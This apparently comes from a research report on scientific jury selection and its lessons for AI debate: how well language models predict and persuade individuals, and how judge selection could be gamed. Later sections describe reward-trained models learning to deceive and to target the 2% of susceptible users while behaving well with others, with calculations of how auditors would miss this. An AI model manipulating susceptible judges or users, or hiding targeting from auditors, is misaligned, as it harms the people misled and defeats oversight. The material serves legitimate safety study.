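Researchers later checked how the defence had chosen its jury in one famous case, the 1974 New York trial of John Mitchell, President Nixon's former attorney general, and Maurice Stans, who had also served in Nixon's administration. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to obstruct an investigation of the financier Robert Vesco in return for a $200,000 contribution to Nixon's re-election campaign. The jury acquitted both men. The defence had used an opinion survey, and about three weeks after the verdict the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Science: Threatening the Jury Trial".

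Hans Zeisel published a different view in the *New York Times* on the same day. He then co-wrote *The Jury Selection in the Mitchell-Stans Conspiracy Trial* (1976), which reconstructs the selection from the court record and newspaper interviews with jurors. The researchers asked for a copy of the survey. The defence side promised one, but it never arrived, so they could not examine the main evidence for the claim.

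The record contains another explanation. Defendants tried together normally share ten strikes, but the judge gave these two ten each because of the hostile publicity. When the prosecution objected that this would decide the case in advance, the defence offered to let it have eight instead of six. The defence had 20 strikes to the prosecution's eight, not counting the three more that each side received for choosing alternates.

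The model from the earlier worked example shows roughly how much the judge's ruling helped the defence. Suppose the evidence would divide the pool evenly, the court calls 40 people, and both sides forecast equally well, at r = 0.3. The defence removes the 20 people it likes least and the prosecution removes eight. The share of guilty votes on the first ballot falls from 50% to about 45%, and the chance of conviction falls from 45% to about 35%. This ten-point gain for the defence would come from the judge's ruling, since both sides are equally good at reading jurors.

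The study also examined one juror, a Mr Choa. An acquaintance described his politics as "to the right of Ivan the Terrible", which would have been useful for the defence to know. But Mitchell's lawyer, Peter Fleming, said that the defence had made no inquiries about him. Fleming wanted him because of a remark Choa made under questioning about a contest between those in the administration and those who had left it. If that account is right, the survey had little to do with the defence's choice of Choa.

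### How reviewers and consultants judge the method

In a 1990 review, Diamond credited scientific jury selection with "modest success" and noted that it made lawyers and their clients more confident. She advised lawyers considering hiring a consultant to be wary. Two decades later, Lieberman thought the research was still too flawed to support a clear conclusion and called for better evaluations.

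The two reviews can be reconciled fairly easily. Horowitz's results suggest that the method helps in some cases and harms in others, so an average over a handful of cases depends on which ones the researchers happened to pick.

In 2008, Gary Giewat, a social psychologist who works as a consultant, reviewed the book *Scientific Jury Selection*, by Lieberman and Bruce Sales. The book's answer to whether the method works is yes, no and maybe. Giewat accepts that evidence matters more than jurors' characteristics, but he argues that explaining even 1% to 10% of the variation in verdicts could be especially valuable in close cases. Those shares correspond to an r of 0.1 to 0.32, and his argument is sound at the upper end.

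The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (2022) rejects strikes based on race or sex. It describes the consultant's job as removing people who cannot be impartial about the issues in the trial, which requires time for lawyers to ask about jurors' experiences and beliefs. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, consultants' profiles relied heavily on demographic traits. In the McMartin case, consultants marked Hispanic and Native American jurors as more inclined to convict.

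Research supports the society's preference for questions about the case. The long, specific questionnaires that Salerno and colleagues tested predicted verdicts far better than the short questions many judges use. But a lawyer who asked good questions without a consultant might do nearly as well. To show what consultants add, researchers would have to ask consultants and trial lawyers to forecast the votes of the same jurors from the same answers.

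The society also points out that its members often interview jurors after a trial. They can learn a good deal about the evidence this way but, like the lawyers, they never find out how the people they removed would have voted.

In the wrongful-termination experiment, three professional consultants forecast verdicts with an r of 0.37, which gives some idea of the possible gain. Suppose that in an evenly balanced felony trial, with ten defence strikes and six prosecution strikes, a lawyer working alone manages an r of 0.15 and hiring consultants raises it to 0.37. The 0.15 is only a guess.

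| Who hires consultants | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 43% |
| Defence only | 26% |
| Prosecution only | 56% |
| Both sides | 39% |

These gains are probably overestimates, because the consultants in the experiment had full questionnaires and the researchers left out undecided jurors. The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. A side gains most when its opponent has no consultant, and most of that advantage disappears once both sides have one. This would explain why each side in a large civil suit feels it has to hire a consultant, even if the two sides together get little for the fees.

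Strier proposed requiring each side to disclose that it is using a consultant and to share its surveys, so that the other side could respond. He also suggested that courts appoint consultants for poor defendants, as a Los Angeles court did in the trial over the beating of Reginald Denny.

### Investigating jurors and scoring them by computer

Consultants can gather information about prospective jurors before they answer any questions. Cleary describes investigators who talk to a prospective juror's neighbours, colleagues or fellow church members. They also drive past jurors' homes, take photographs, and check voting, court and property records. Critics object that this invades jurors' privacy.

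An investigator can do much of this from the office, because many people post their opinions on social media under their own names. Companies also sell software that collects public information about jurors and uses it to score them. Scores based on old posts avoid one weakness of questioning in court, which is that people may answer to impress the judge.

However, old posts are rarely about the case, so a program would usually have to infer a person's attitudes from the posts and then a vote from the attitudes. The early consultants' forecasts from background traits were so weak because they relied on the same two steps.

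The random forest that beat three consultants used questionnaires and verdicts from the case itself. Public records contain neither, so the forest's success doesn't show how well software that relies on those records works. To test the software, someone independent of the seller would have to record its scores before a trial or mock trial, then compare them with the jurors' votes.

### Choosing jurors and rehearsing the case

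Consultants also help clients decide what to say. They run focus groups, in which local people react to parts of the case, and mock trials, in which a lawyer can try out the whole case. Some hire a shadow jury, whose members resemble the real jurors and give their reactions during the trial. Others coach witnesses or use what they know about the seated jurors to help with the closing argument.

Giewat thinks that Lieberman and Sales gave jury selection too much attention, and that lawyers may get more value from research before the trial. Strier likewise suggested that consultants might be most useful for helping lawyers present evidence. Both are opinions, but there are reasons to take them seriously. Strikes are limited in number and the opponent's strikes cancel part of the gain, whereas no rule limits how often a lawyer may rehearse. A clearer argument can also influence every juror,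 including those no forecast would have identified.

When the same firm helps choose the jury and prepare the case, researchers can't tell from a win which service helped. Joan Little's defence team combined the two even during jury selection. After deciding to accept a juror, its lawyers sometimes asked a few more easy questions to educate the juror and build rapport. Researchers could separate the two effects by staging the same mock trial in four versions, with a jury either chosen by consultants or drawn at random, and a case either rehearsed or unrehearsed.

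Mock trials also improve jury selection, because they produce verdicts on the case itself. If mock jurors over 60 distrust a particular witness, a lawyer can strike older jurors or call a different witness.

Rehearsal can inform the real jury as well as mislead it. If half of a mock jury misreads a chart, redrawing it helps the real jury understand the evidence. But if the mock jury responds better when the lawyer leaves out an awkward fact, rehearsal makes the case more persuasive and less informative, and it is up to the opponent to supply the missing fact.

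Cost limits how many mock trials a law firm can run, since each one needs a new group of paid participants. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model of the human judge, which would remove much of that limit. An AI debater could rehearse against the model thousands of times, but it would learn to persuade real judges only to the extent that the model resembled them.

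## How well AI systems can model and persuade a particular person

Rehearsing against a model of the judge would help an AI debater only if the model predicts that particular judge, rather than people in general, and the best argument varies from judge to judge. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, using surveys for the first and persuasion experiments for the second.

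### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers and choices were.

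The researchers gave a language model information about one person, told it to imitate that person, and asked it survey questions without showing it the person's answers. They first did this with GPT-4o and later repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5's predictions matched people's answers to 150 questions.

| Source of the forecast | Matched the person's answer |
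|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic traits only | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

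Using demographic traits raised accuracy about one percentage point above guessing the most common answer, and adding the interview raised it nine more. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well, since the forecasts still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

The best-known figure from the original version of this work is 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalised, meaning the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Normalising makes a weak forecast look strong. On the newer figures, always giving the most common answer would match people's answers 59.3% of the time, but because people matched their own answers only 79.5% of the time, the normalised score would be 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%.

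Correlations are easier to compare with the jury research. Park and colleagues estimate that, on yes/no questions, the leanings behind the forecasts correlate at 0.76 with the leanings behind people's answers, compared with 0.88 between a person's two sets of answers. If a question divides people evenly, a correlation of 0.76 between leanings corresponds to about 0.55 between the forecasts and the answers. This is between the consultants' 0.37 and the random forest's 0.63 in the wrongful-termination experiment.

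A verdict is probably harder to forecast than these survey answers. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The economic games were a harder test because people had to act rather than describe themselves. In the games, the interviews and surveys didn't help at all, and the simulations did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone. It is unclear whether judging a debate is more like answering a survey or playing one of these games.

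The results do suggest that a debater could skip the consultants' local survey. Park and colleagues did the equivalent of such a survey by training decision trees on other participants' answers to each target question, and the trees were right 72.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well without seeing anyone's answers to those questions. (Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they had collected the data before then.)

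### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person from data about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

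Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, compared with 0.15 for twins that knew only demographic traits. With the same strikes, a lawyer who relied on the full twins would gain about half as much as one who relied on the three consultants. The researchers also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best set-up reached only 0.23. Correlations were lower on political questions, which suggests that a judge's vote on a political debate would be harder to forecast.

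Some of the correlations Park and colleagues report are much higher than this, partly because they measure something else. Peng and colleagues point out that the original version of the interview study calculated each correlation across the questions one person answered, rather than across people. If most people score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, a forecast that gave everyone the average personality would correlate well with most individuals' scores but would not show how those individuals differ. In the newer results, simulations based on demographic traits had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality scores, but their average error was the same as if they had predicted the average score for everyone. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a lawyer choosing between two jurors, or a debater working out which of two judges it faces.

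*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) studied people who resemble debate judges more closely: 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people argued about propositions and voted on which side they supported. Nine small open-weight models predicted the latest 20% of each user's recorded stances. Their average macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" and is close to the share of correct predictions when the two are equally common, was 50.5% with no information about the user, 56.0% with demographic traits, 56.5% with the earlier 80% of the user's stances, and 57.8% with both. The best model reached 63.5%.

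Past stances helped most on subjects such as sport and entertainment. On politics and religion, demographic traits accounted for most of the improvement. A judge's record of past opinions may therefore help less on the subjects where debates over values are most likely, although larger models might make better use of it.

The table puts these results on one scale. The figures marked "about" are conversions that assume evenly divided questions.

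| Forecast | Correlation with individuals' answers |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, demographic traits | 0.15 |
| Peng and colleagues, 500 answers | 0.20 |
| Malone and colleagues, average model, traits and past stances | about 0.16 |
| Malone and colleagues, best model, traits and past stances | about 0.27 |
| Murthy and colleagues, three consultants | 0.37 |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey, yes/no questions | about 0.55 |
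| Murthy and colleagues, random forest | 0.63 |

How closely the data relate to the question seems to explain this order better than the amount of data does. The twins had answers to 500 questions, while the random forest had only 29 facts about each juror, but the jurors' questionnaire asked about fairness and discrimination at work, the subject of the case.

### Groups are easier than individuals

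Language models do better at predicting how a group will answer on average. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested this on opinion surveys with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time. On questions it had not seen, about 4.5 people in every 100 would have had to change their answers for the predicted results to match the real ones. Using the national result as the prediction for every group would have raised that to 5.6.

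A forecast can be accurate for a group and still be of little use for individuals. If 60% of older people support a policy, a model can predict that share exactly, but predicting support for each older person would be wrong 40% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tried to predict people's personality scores from text they had written, and found that low average error did not show that a model could predict individuals. Most of the models' predictions were close to what they would have guessed for anyone. Group averages are enough for choosing which groups to recruit judges from, but a debater facing one judge needs to know about that person.

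Forecasts of a group's average answer can also be wrong. In 105 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues measured, the digital twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average. The typical gap was 0.35 standard deviations, about the error a researcher would make by asking eight to ten people instead of everyone.

### Forecasting verdicts

Few researchers have tested whether language models can forecast the votes of real judges or jurors. The closest test, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), uses 751 votes from Debate.org on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. Voters had recorded whether they agreed with one side, the other or neither, both before and after reading the debate. Given a voter's traits, GPT-4 correctly predicted their position before the debate 43% of the time, compared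 with 39% for crowdworkers and 33% for random guessing. When it was also given the debate, it correctly predicted their position afterwards 44% of the time.

Decision trees trained on other voters' traits and votes on the same issue correctly predicted a voter's position before the debate 58% of the time. Other people's decisions on the same question were therefore more useful for prediction than the language model's general knowledge, as in the wrongful-termination experiment. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the interview study suggests that newer models have closed much of this gap when they are given a lot of information about the person.

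*DRAssist* (2025) describes a forecast of individual US Supreme Court justices' votes that was right 83% of the time while ignoring what the cases were about. It used the justices' earlier votes and the other eight votes in the same case, which nobody knows before the decision. A debater facing a single judge would have only the earlier votes.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses language models as the jurors. The simulated jurors showed patterns that psychologists have found in real ones, such as early impressions that are hard to shift and decisions that follow ideology. Matching these general patterns is weak evidence that a simulation would vote like the particular person it imitates. The simulated jurors also only read text and didn't deliberate.

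In the wrongful-termination experiment, Murthy and colleagues' random forest was equally accurate with and without jurors' race and gender, because nearly all the useful information was in their attitudes. Hiding judges' demographic traits would therefore do little to keep a debater from profiling them if it could still learn what they think.

### What personal information adds to an argument

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), a randomised trial in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. The trial measured whether participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards.

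When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than if they had debated a human. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If someone had a 50% chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, the chance would be about 64% against GPT-4 with the information and 55% without it. Having the same information gave human debaters no detectable advantage.

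Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, but the value of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives odds about 50% higher with the information. Each condition had only about 150 debates, so by a rough calculation the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to about a doubling.

Larger experiments have mostly found less benefit from personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) lists Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 experiment among those that found no benefit from personalising messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found only small effects from personalisation and much larger ones from filling replies with facts. But it also cites a 2024 study by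 Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

These results may differ because tailoring helps more when the untailored argument is weak. In Salvi and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 without personal information was not clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that the studies that found little value in tailoring compared it with strong generic prompts, which may already include the points that would have persuaded each person. Sample size may also matter, since small trials that happen to overestimate an effect attract the most attention.

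Tailoring may also make a model less persuasive. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), people debated a language model and rated their opinion before and after. A simple version of the model shifted opinions by an average of 0.78 scale points, and a personalised version shifted them by 0.48. The margin of error on the second figure was nearly as large as the figure itself, so the personalised version may not have been worse. A version that combined personalisation with statistics, some of them made up, shifted opinions the most.

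*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* compared generic charity appeals, personalised ones, and ones personalised using wrong information. Some were written by language models and some by people. The personalised appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one of the two studies, while the wrongly personalised appeals did worse than both other kinds in both studies.

This cost links tailoring to the predictive correlation r. Suppose judges come in two equally common types. An argument aimed at a judge's own type raises the debater's chance of winning by g, and one aimed at the other type lowers it by g. If the debater identifies the type correctly with probability p, its average gain is

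p × g − (1 − p) × g = (2p − 1) × g.

If judges are of two equally common types and the debater identifies a judge's type correctly with probability p, the correlation r between the forecast and the true type is 2p − 1. Tailoring then gains r × g, where g is the gain from perfect knowledge. Striking jurors also yields only the fraction r of what perfect knowledge would. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, the debater would identify 60% of judges correctly and get a fifth of the possible gain.

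Weak forecasts do harm if a mismatched argument lowers the chance of winning more than a matched one raises it. If a match raises the chance by g and a mismatch lowers it by 2g, the debater needs to be right about two thirds of judges to break even, which requires an r of about 0.33. Below that, it should use the generic argument unless it can tell which of its forecasts are reliable.

### AI against expert persuaders

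AI systems have beaten some very good human persuaders without any obvious help from knowing their audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

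| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

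The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference between humans and AI.

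The advantage therefore doesn't appear to come from knowing the audience. The researchers gave every model the same strategy to use with everyone, which was to provide information. A personal approach didn't help humans much either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

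Making many claims may partly substitute for knowing the audience, though. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could raise the chance of including the argument a person is most receptive to. But the 2018 debate proposal limits the length of statements, and two copies of the same model would be equally fast, so neither side would gain an edge by making more claims. Choosing the right few claims would then matter more, and knowing the judge could help more than it did in these experiments, though nobody has tested this.

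The experiments also had no opponent to point out errors. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An opponent in an AI debate would attack false claims, so these results describe judges without that help.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. An AI that described the concrete results of donations raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect a debate judge, who votes straight away.

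### How training on verdicts could teach tailoring

An AI debater could learn to tailor its arguments without anyone asking it to. Suppose judges are of different types z, and a type makes up a share P(z) of the pool. Let H(z, y) be the chance that a judge of type z votes for argument y. If the debater can tell which type it is facing, it can choose the best argument for each, and its win rate is

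Σ P(z) × max H(z, y),

where the maximum is over arguments and the sum is over types. If it can't tell, it has to choose one argument for everyone, and the best it can do is

max Σ P(z) × H(z, y).

A debater that uses the best argument for each type of judge wins at least as often as one that uses the same argument for all types, and they win equally often only if a single argument is best for every type. Training that rewards wins therefore favours tailoring whenever the debater can see a clue to the judge's type and different arguments work best on different types.

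This holds even if few judges are susceptible. Suppose 2% of judges are susceptible to a misleading argument, which wins 90% of debates before them and 20% before other judges. An honest argument wins 50% before either group. Using the misleading argument on everyone would win 21% of debates, so training would discourage it. Using it only on the susceptible judges, and the honest argument on the rest, would win 50.8%. That is only slightly more than honesty wins overall, but the debater would win 90% of debates before the judges it can mislead. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen debates would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible judge.

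Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would recognise susceptible people in real life.

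*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found similar targeting when the model could see users' traits. When the user's type is hidden during training, a model in theory learns what works on average across all types, so it can't single anyone out, but it may treat everyone a little worse. The title refers to this second case, in which the model became more willing to endorse what users had done.

A debater that only exchanges statements with its opponent may have few clues about the judge. The judge's questions during the debate would give it some clues, and a record of the judge's past verdicts would give it more. Removing these clues would make it harder to tailor arguments to one person, but training would still reward whatever persuades the average judge, including arguments that exploit errors most judges make.

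## How much a debater could gain by choosing its judges

A debater that argues the same way before everyone can still gain if it or the debate's organizer chooses the judges. A company might stage a debate over whether its product is safe and pick judges it expects to say yes. The gain depends on the same four quantities as in jury selection.

| What sets the gain | Jurors | Judges of an AI debate |
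|---|---|---|
| How much the deciders differ | Twelve people's leanings partly average out | One person decides, unless the scheme uses a panel |
| How well a side can forecast them | Hurried answers in open court, and no past votes | Possibly questionnaires, interviews and a long record of verdicts |
| How many a side can reject | A number fixed by law, such as 10 of 28 | Whatever the scheme allows, up to everyone but one |
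| What the opponent can undo | It strikes too, with more or less skill | Everything, if both debaters are copies of one network and both may object; nothing, if an operator chooses alone |

The first three rows favour whoever chooses the judges of an AI debate. The last row could cancel that gain or leave it intact, so the rules for choosing judges matter more than the debaters' skill. Two existing systems let the parties help choose who decides, with very different results.

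### Arbitrators chosen from a list

Customers of American brokerage firms almost always agree to settle disputes by arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. The regulator FINRA runs these cases. For each arbitrator needed, a computer draws a random list of names, traditionally ten. Each side may strike up to four and then ranks the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking is appointed. Both sides follow the same rules, but the firm has usually been through many arbitrations and the customer none.

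Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They compared each arbitrator's awards with those of other arbitrators in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

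For 536 disputes, the data also include the lists from which the two sides chose. Among the arbitrators randomly drawn for these lists, those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get a case than those who gave above-average awards. If the two sides had been equally good at striking arbitrators, neither type would have had an advantage.

The lists let the economists compare arbitrators within a single dispute, where the claim is the same for all of them, so weaker claims shouldn't explain why some arbitrators look industry-friendly. The firms' advantage also fell by more than half after 2007, when FINRA replaced unlimited strikes with four per list. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in arbitration got arbitrators whose awards ran about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators that customers with no lawyer got. This comparison is weaker, because people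 who find a specialist probably differ in other ways.

Customers could in principle learn what the firms know by repeating the economists' analysis, since FINRA sends them a report on each arbitrator that lists past cases. Few people would do that for one dispute, but firms can reuse the results and reportedly keep their own lists of arbitrators to strike.

Choosing arbitrators this way may also change how they decide. FINRA pays them only for the cases they get, so they have a reason to please the side that knows how each of them leans. Egan and colleagues modeled this by assuming that firms know every arbitrator's leaning exactly and customers know none of them. In the model, choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by eight percentage points, or about $60,000. About 60% of the increase comes from ending the firms' strikes, and 40% from arbitrators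 no longer shading their awards to win work. The 40% depends heavily on the model, since comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a tilt they all share.

The same model predicts that some popular reforms would backfire. Either raising the strikes from four to six a side or doubling the arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by about six points. If customers knew as much as firms, extra strikes would instead move awards towards the middle.

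Two copies of one AI model would know equally much about their judges, so neither would have the customers' disadvantage. In a debate between a company's newest model and an outside critic's weaker one, the critic's model might know less about the judges. In either case, judges who are paid only when a party picks them would have the same incentive as the arbitrators to slant their decisions.

### Judge rankings in debating tournaments

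American school and college debaters also rank and strike their judges, under a system called mutual preference judging. Each side rates everyone in the judge pool before the tournament, and a computer looks for a judge whom both sides rate equally. FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging*, one league's rules for 2024–25, lets each side strike at most 10% of the judges. The rules put matching ratings ahead of high ones, so the computer would choose a judge whom both sides call marginal rather than one whom one side calls good and the other acceptable.

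*Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* counts the results of 2,928 preliminary rounds of Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format, at four large tournaments. Debaters divided the judges into five tiers of 18% each and struck 8%. In 87% of rounds, the judge was in both debaters' top tier.

This works because two debaters can prefer the same judges. If their rankings were unrelated, about three judges in a pool of 100 would be in both top tiers, and a computer could often assign one of them, whereas no judge would be in both if one debater's best judges were always the other's worst. Competitors argue either side of a topic from one round to the next, so they mostly choose judges based on the judges' taste in argument rather than their opinion on the question.

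In an AI debate over whether a town should fund a clinic or a library, a judge who leans towards the clinic helps one debater exactly as much as she hurts the other. The debaters would therefore rank the judges in opposite orders, and the matching rule would pick someone near the middle, much as equal strikes would.

Tournaments also publish judges' stated preferences. *Judge Philosophies* collects statements by coaches, including one from Texas Tech University who has no preference among types of argument but wants to see the two sides clash. *2023 paradigms* is a public dataset of such statements, in which one judge asks debaters in some events not to speak too fast. Both sides get the same information, so it gives neither an advantage in choosing a judge, but both can use it to tailor their arguments.

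### What a record of verdicts adds

Lawyers seldom have access to a juror's past votes, and a juror may never serve twice. A person who judges debates for a living could leave a record of hundreds of verdicts. How much a debater could learn from them depends on how consistent the judge is from one question to the next.

Suppose judges rule on many proposals for public spending, and each verdict counts as 1 for spending and 0 against. Some judges are generally readier to spend than others, and the rest of the variation comes from the particular proposal and from chance. Let ρ be the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the stable difference between judges. Put the verdicts on a scale where their variance is 1. The average of one judge's k past verdicts then has a variance of

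ρ + (1 − ρ) / k,

because only the unstable part averages out. The covariance between this average and the judge's next verdict is ρ, since the stable part is all they have in common. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the predictive correlation:

r = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = ρ √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

| Past verdicts | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
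| 10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The correlation can't rise above √ρ however long the record is, because the unstable part of the next verdict stays unpredictable. With ten verdicts, it reaches about 90% of that limit when ρ is 0.3, but less than 60% when ρ is 0.05.

Nobody has measured ρ for judges of AI debates, but the arbitrators' awards give a rough lower limit. The awards had a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, and the stable differences between arbitrators had a standard deviation of 14, so the stable share of the variance was (14/60)², or about 5%. Case details explained 19% of the variance, and excluding that part raises the stable share to about 7%. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the remaining variance comes from differences in merits that the case details don't capture, and a debater only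 cares how judges would differ over the same question.

Jurors who heard four taped trials voted inconsistently from one type of case to another, which suggests that ρ is low when the questions have little in common. A judge who has ruled on 50 spending proposals may be quite predictable on the next one but hard to predict on animal welfare.

The ceiling of √ρ applies only to forecasts from a judge's average tendency. A debater might do better by studying the reasons judges give, or by learning how other people with similar records voted on the same question. The random forest in the wrongful-termination experiment used the second method and reached 0.63 without any past verdicts from the people whose votes it predicted.

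### Picking one judge out of ten

A lawyer can strike only a few potential jurors and must accept whoever is left, but an operator who chooses one judge from ten candidates in effect strikes nine. The highest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54. So if the operator's forecasts of the candidates' leanings correlate with their actual leanings at r, the chosen judge will lean towards the operator's side by 1.54 × r standard deviations on average.

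If the question divides the pool evenly, a randomly chosen judge votes for the debater half the time. At r = 0.3, the judge forecast to be friendliest out of ten is on average 0.46 standard deviations friendlier than the pool and votes for the debater about 68% of the time. At r = 0.6, the shift is 0.92 standard deviations. That shift alone would raise the chance to 82%, but a strong forecast also screens out many of the unfriendly judges, so the chance is about 85%.

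The table compares this with striking, where one judge is drawn at random from the people left. The comparison assumes the other side has no say in who judges.

| Correlation with leanings | Strike 3 of 10 | Strike 5 of 10 | Pick 1 of 10 | Pick 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 69% | 85% | 96% |

Picking a judge also works on lopsided questions, where strikes gained a jury lawyer very little. If only 15% of the pool would vote for the operator's side, the most favorable-looking of ten judges would do so about 28% of the time at r = 0.3 and 45% at r = 0.6. A majority of twelve jurors will rarely hold an unpopular view, but the operator needs to find only one judge who does.

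Some of these inputs were measured. The correlation between forecasts and verdicts was 0.37 for the three jury consultants and 0.63 for the random forest, though both figures come from jurors who read a summary of one case. The other inputs are assumptions: that leanings follow a bell curve, that the pool divides evenly, that ten candidates are available, and that a judge's leaning persists through a debate as well as a juror's persists through a trial summary.

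Ten past verdicts have a correlation of about 0.29 with a judge's leanings (rather than yes/no votes) if ρ is 0.1, and about 0.62 if ρ is 0.3. Because the right ρ is unknown, 0.3 and 0.6 both match plausible records.

### What debate does to a judge's prior beliefs

It would not matter who judged a debate if a good debate persuaded everyone of the same answer. Two experiments with human judges measured how close debates come to doing that.

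*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people to find 68 with clear views on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either. Judges answered before and after the debate.

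Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 61% to 60%. After a debate, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and sceptics 69%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of judges' leaning here, because scepticism doesn't always favour the wrong answer. A sceptic may readily agree, correctly, that cloth masks work badly. So an operator might still gain from choosing judges by their views, even though the gap in accuracy is only two points.

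Judges' first answers to the specific claim are a better guide. The paper's figures imply that a debater defending the wrong answer won 15% of its debates when the judge started with the right answer and 55% when the judge started with the wrong one. The correlation between first and final answers was about 0.42. It is probably lower among judges of the same claim, because some claims are harder and many judges would get those wrong both times.

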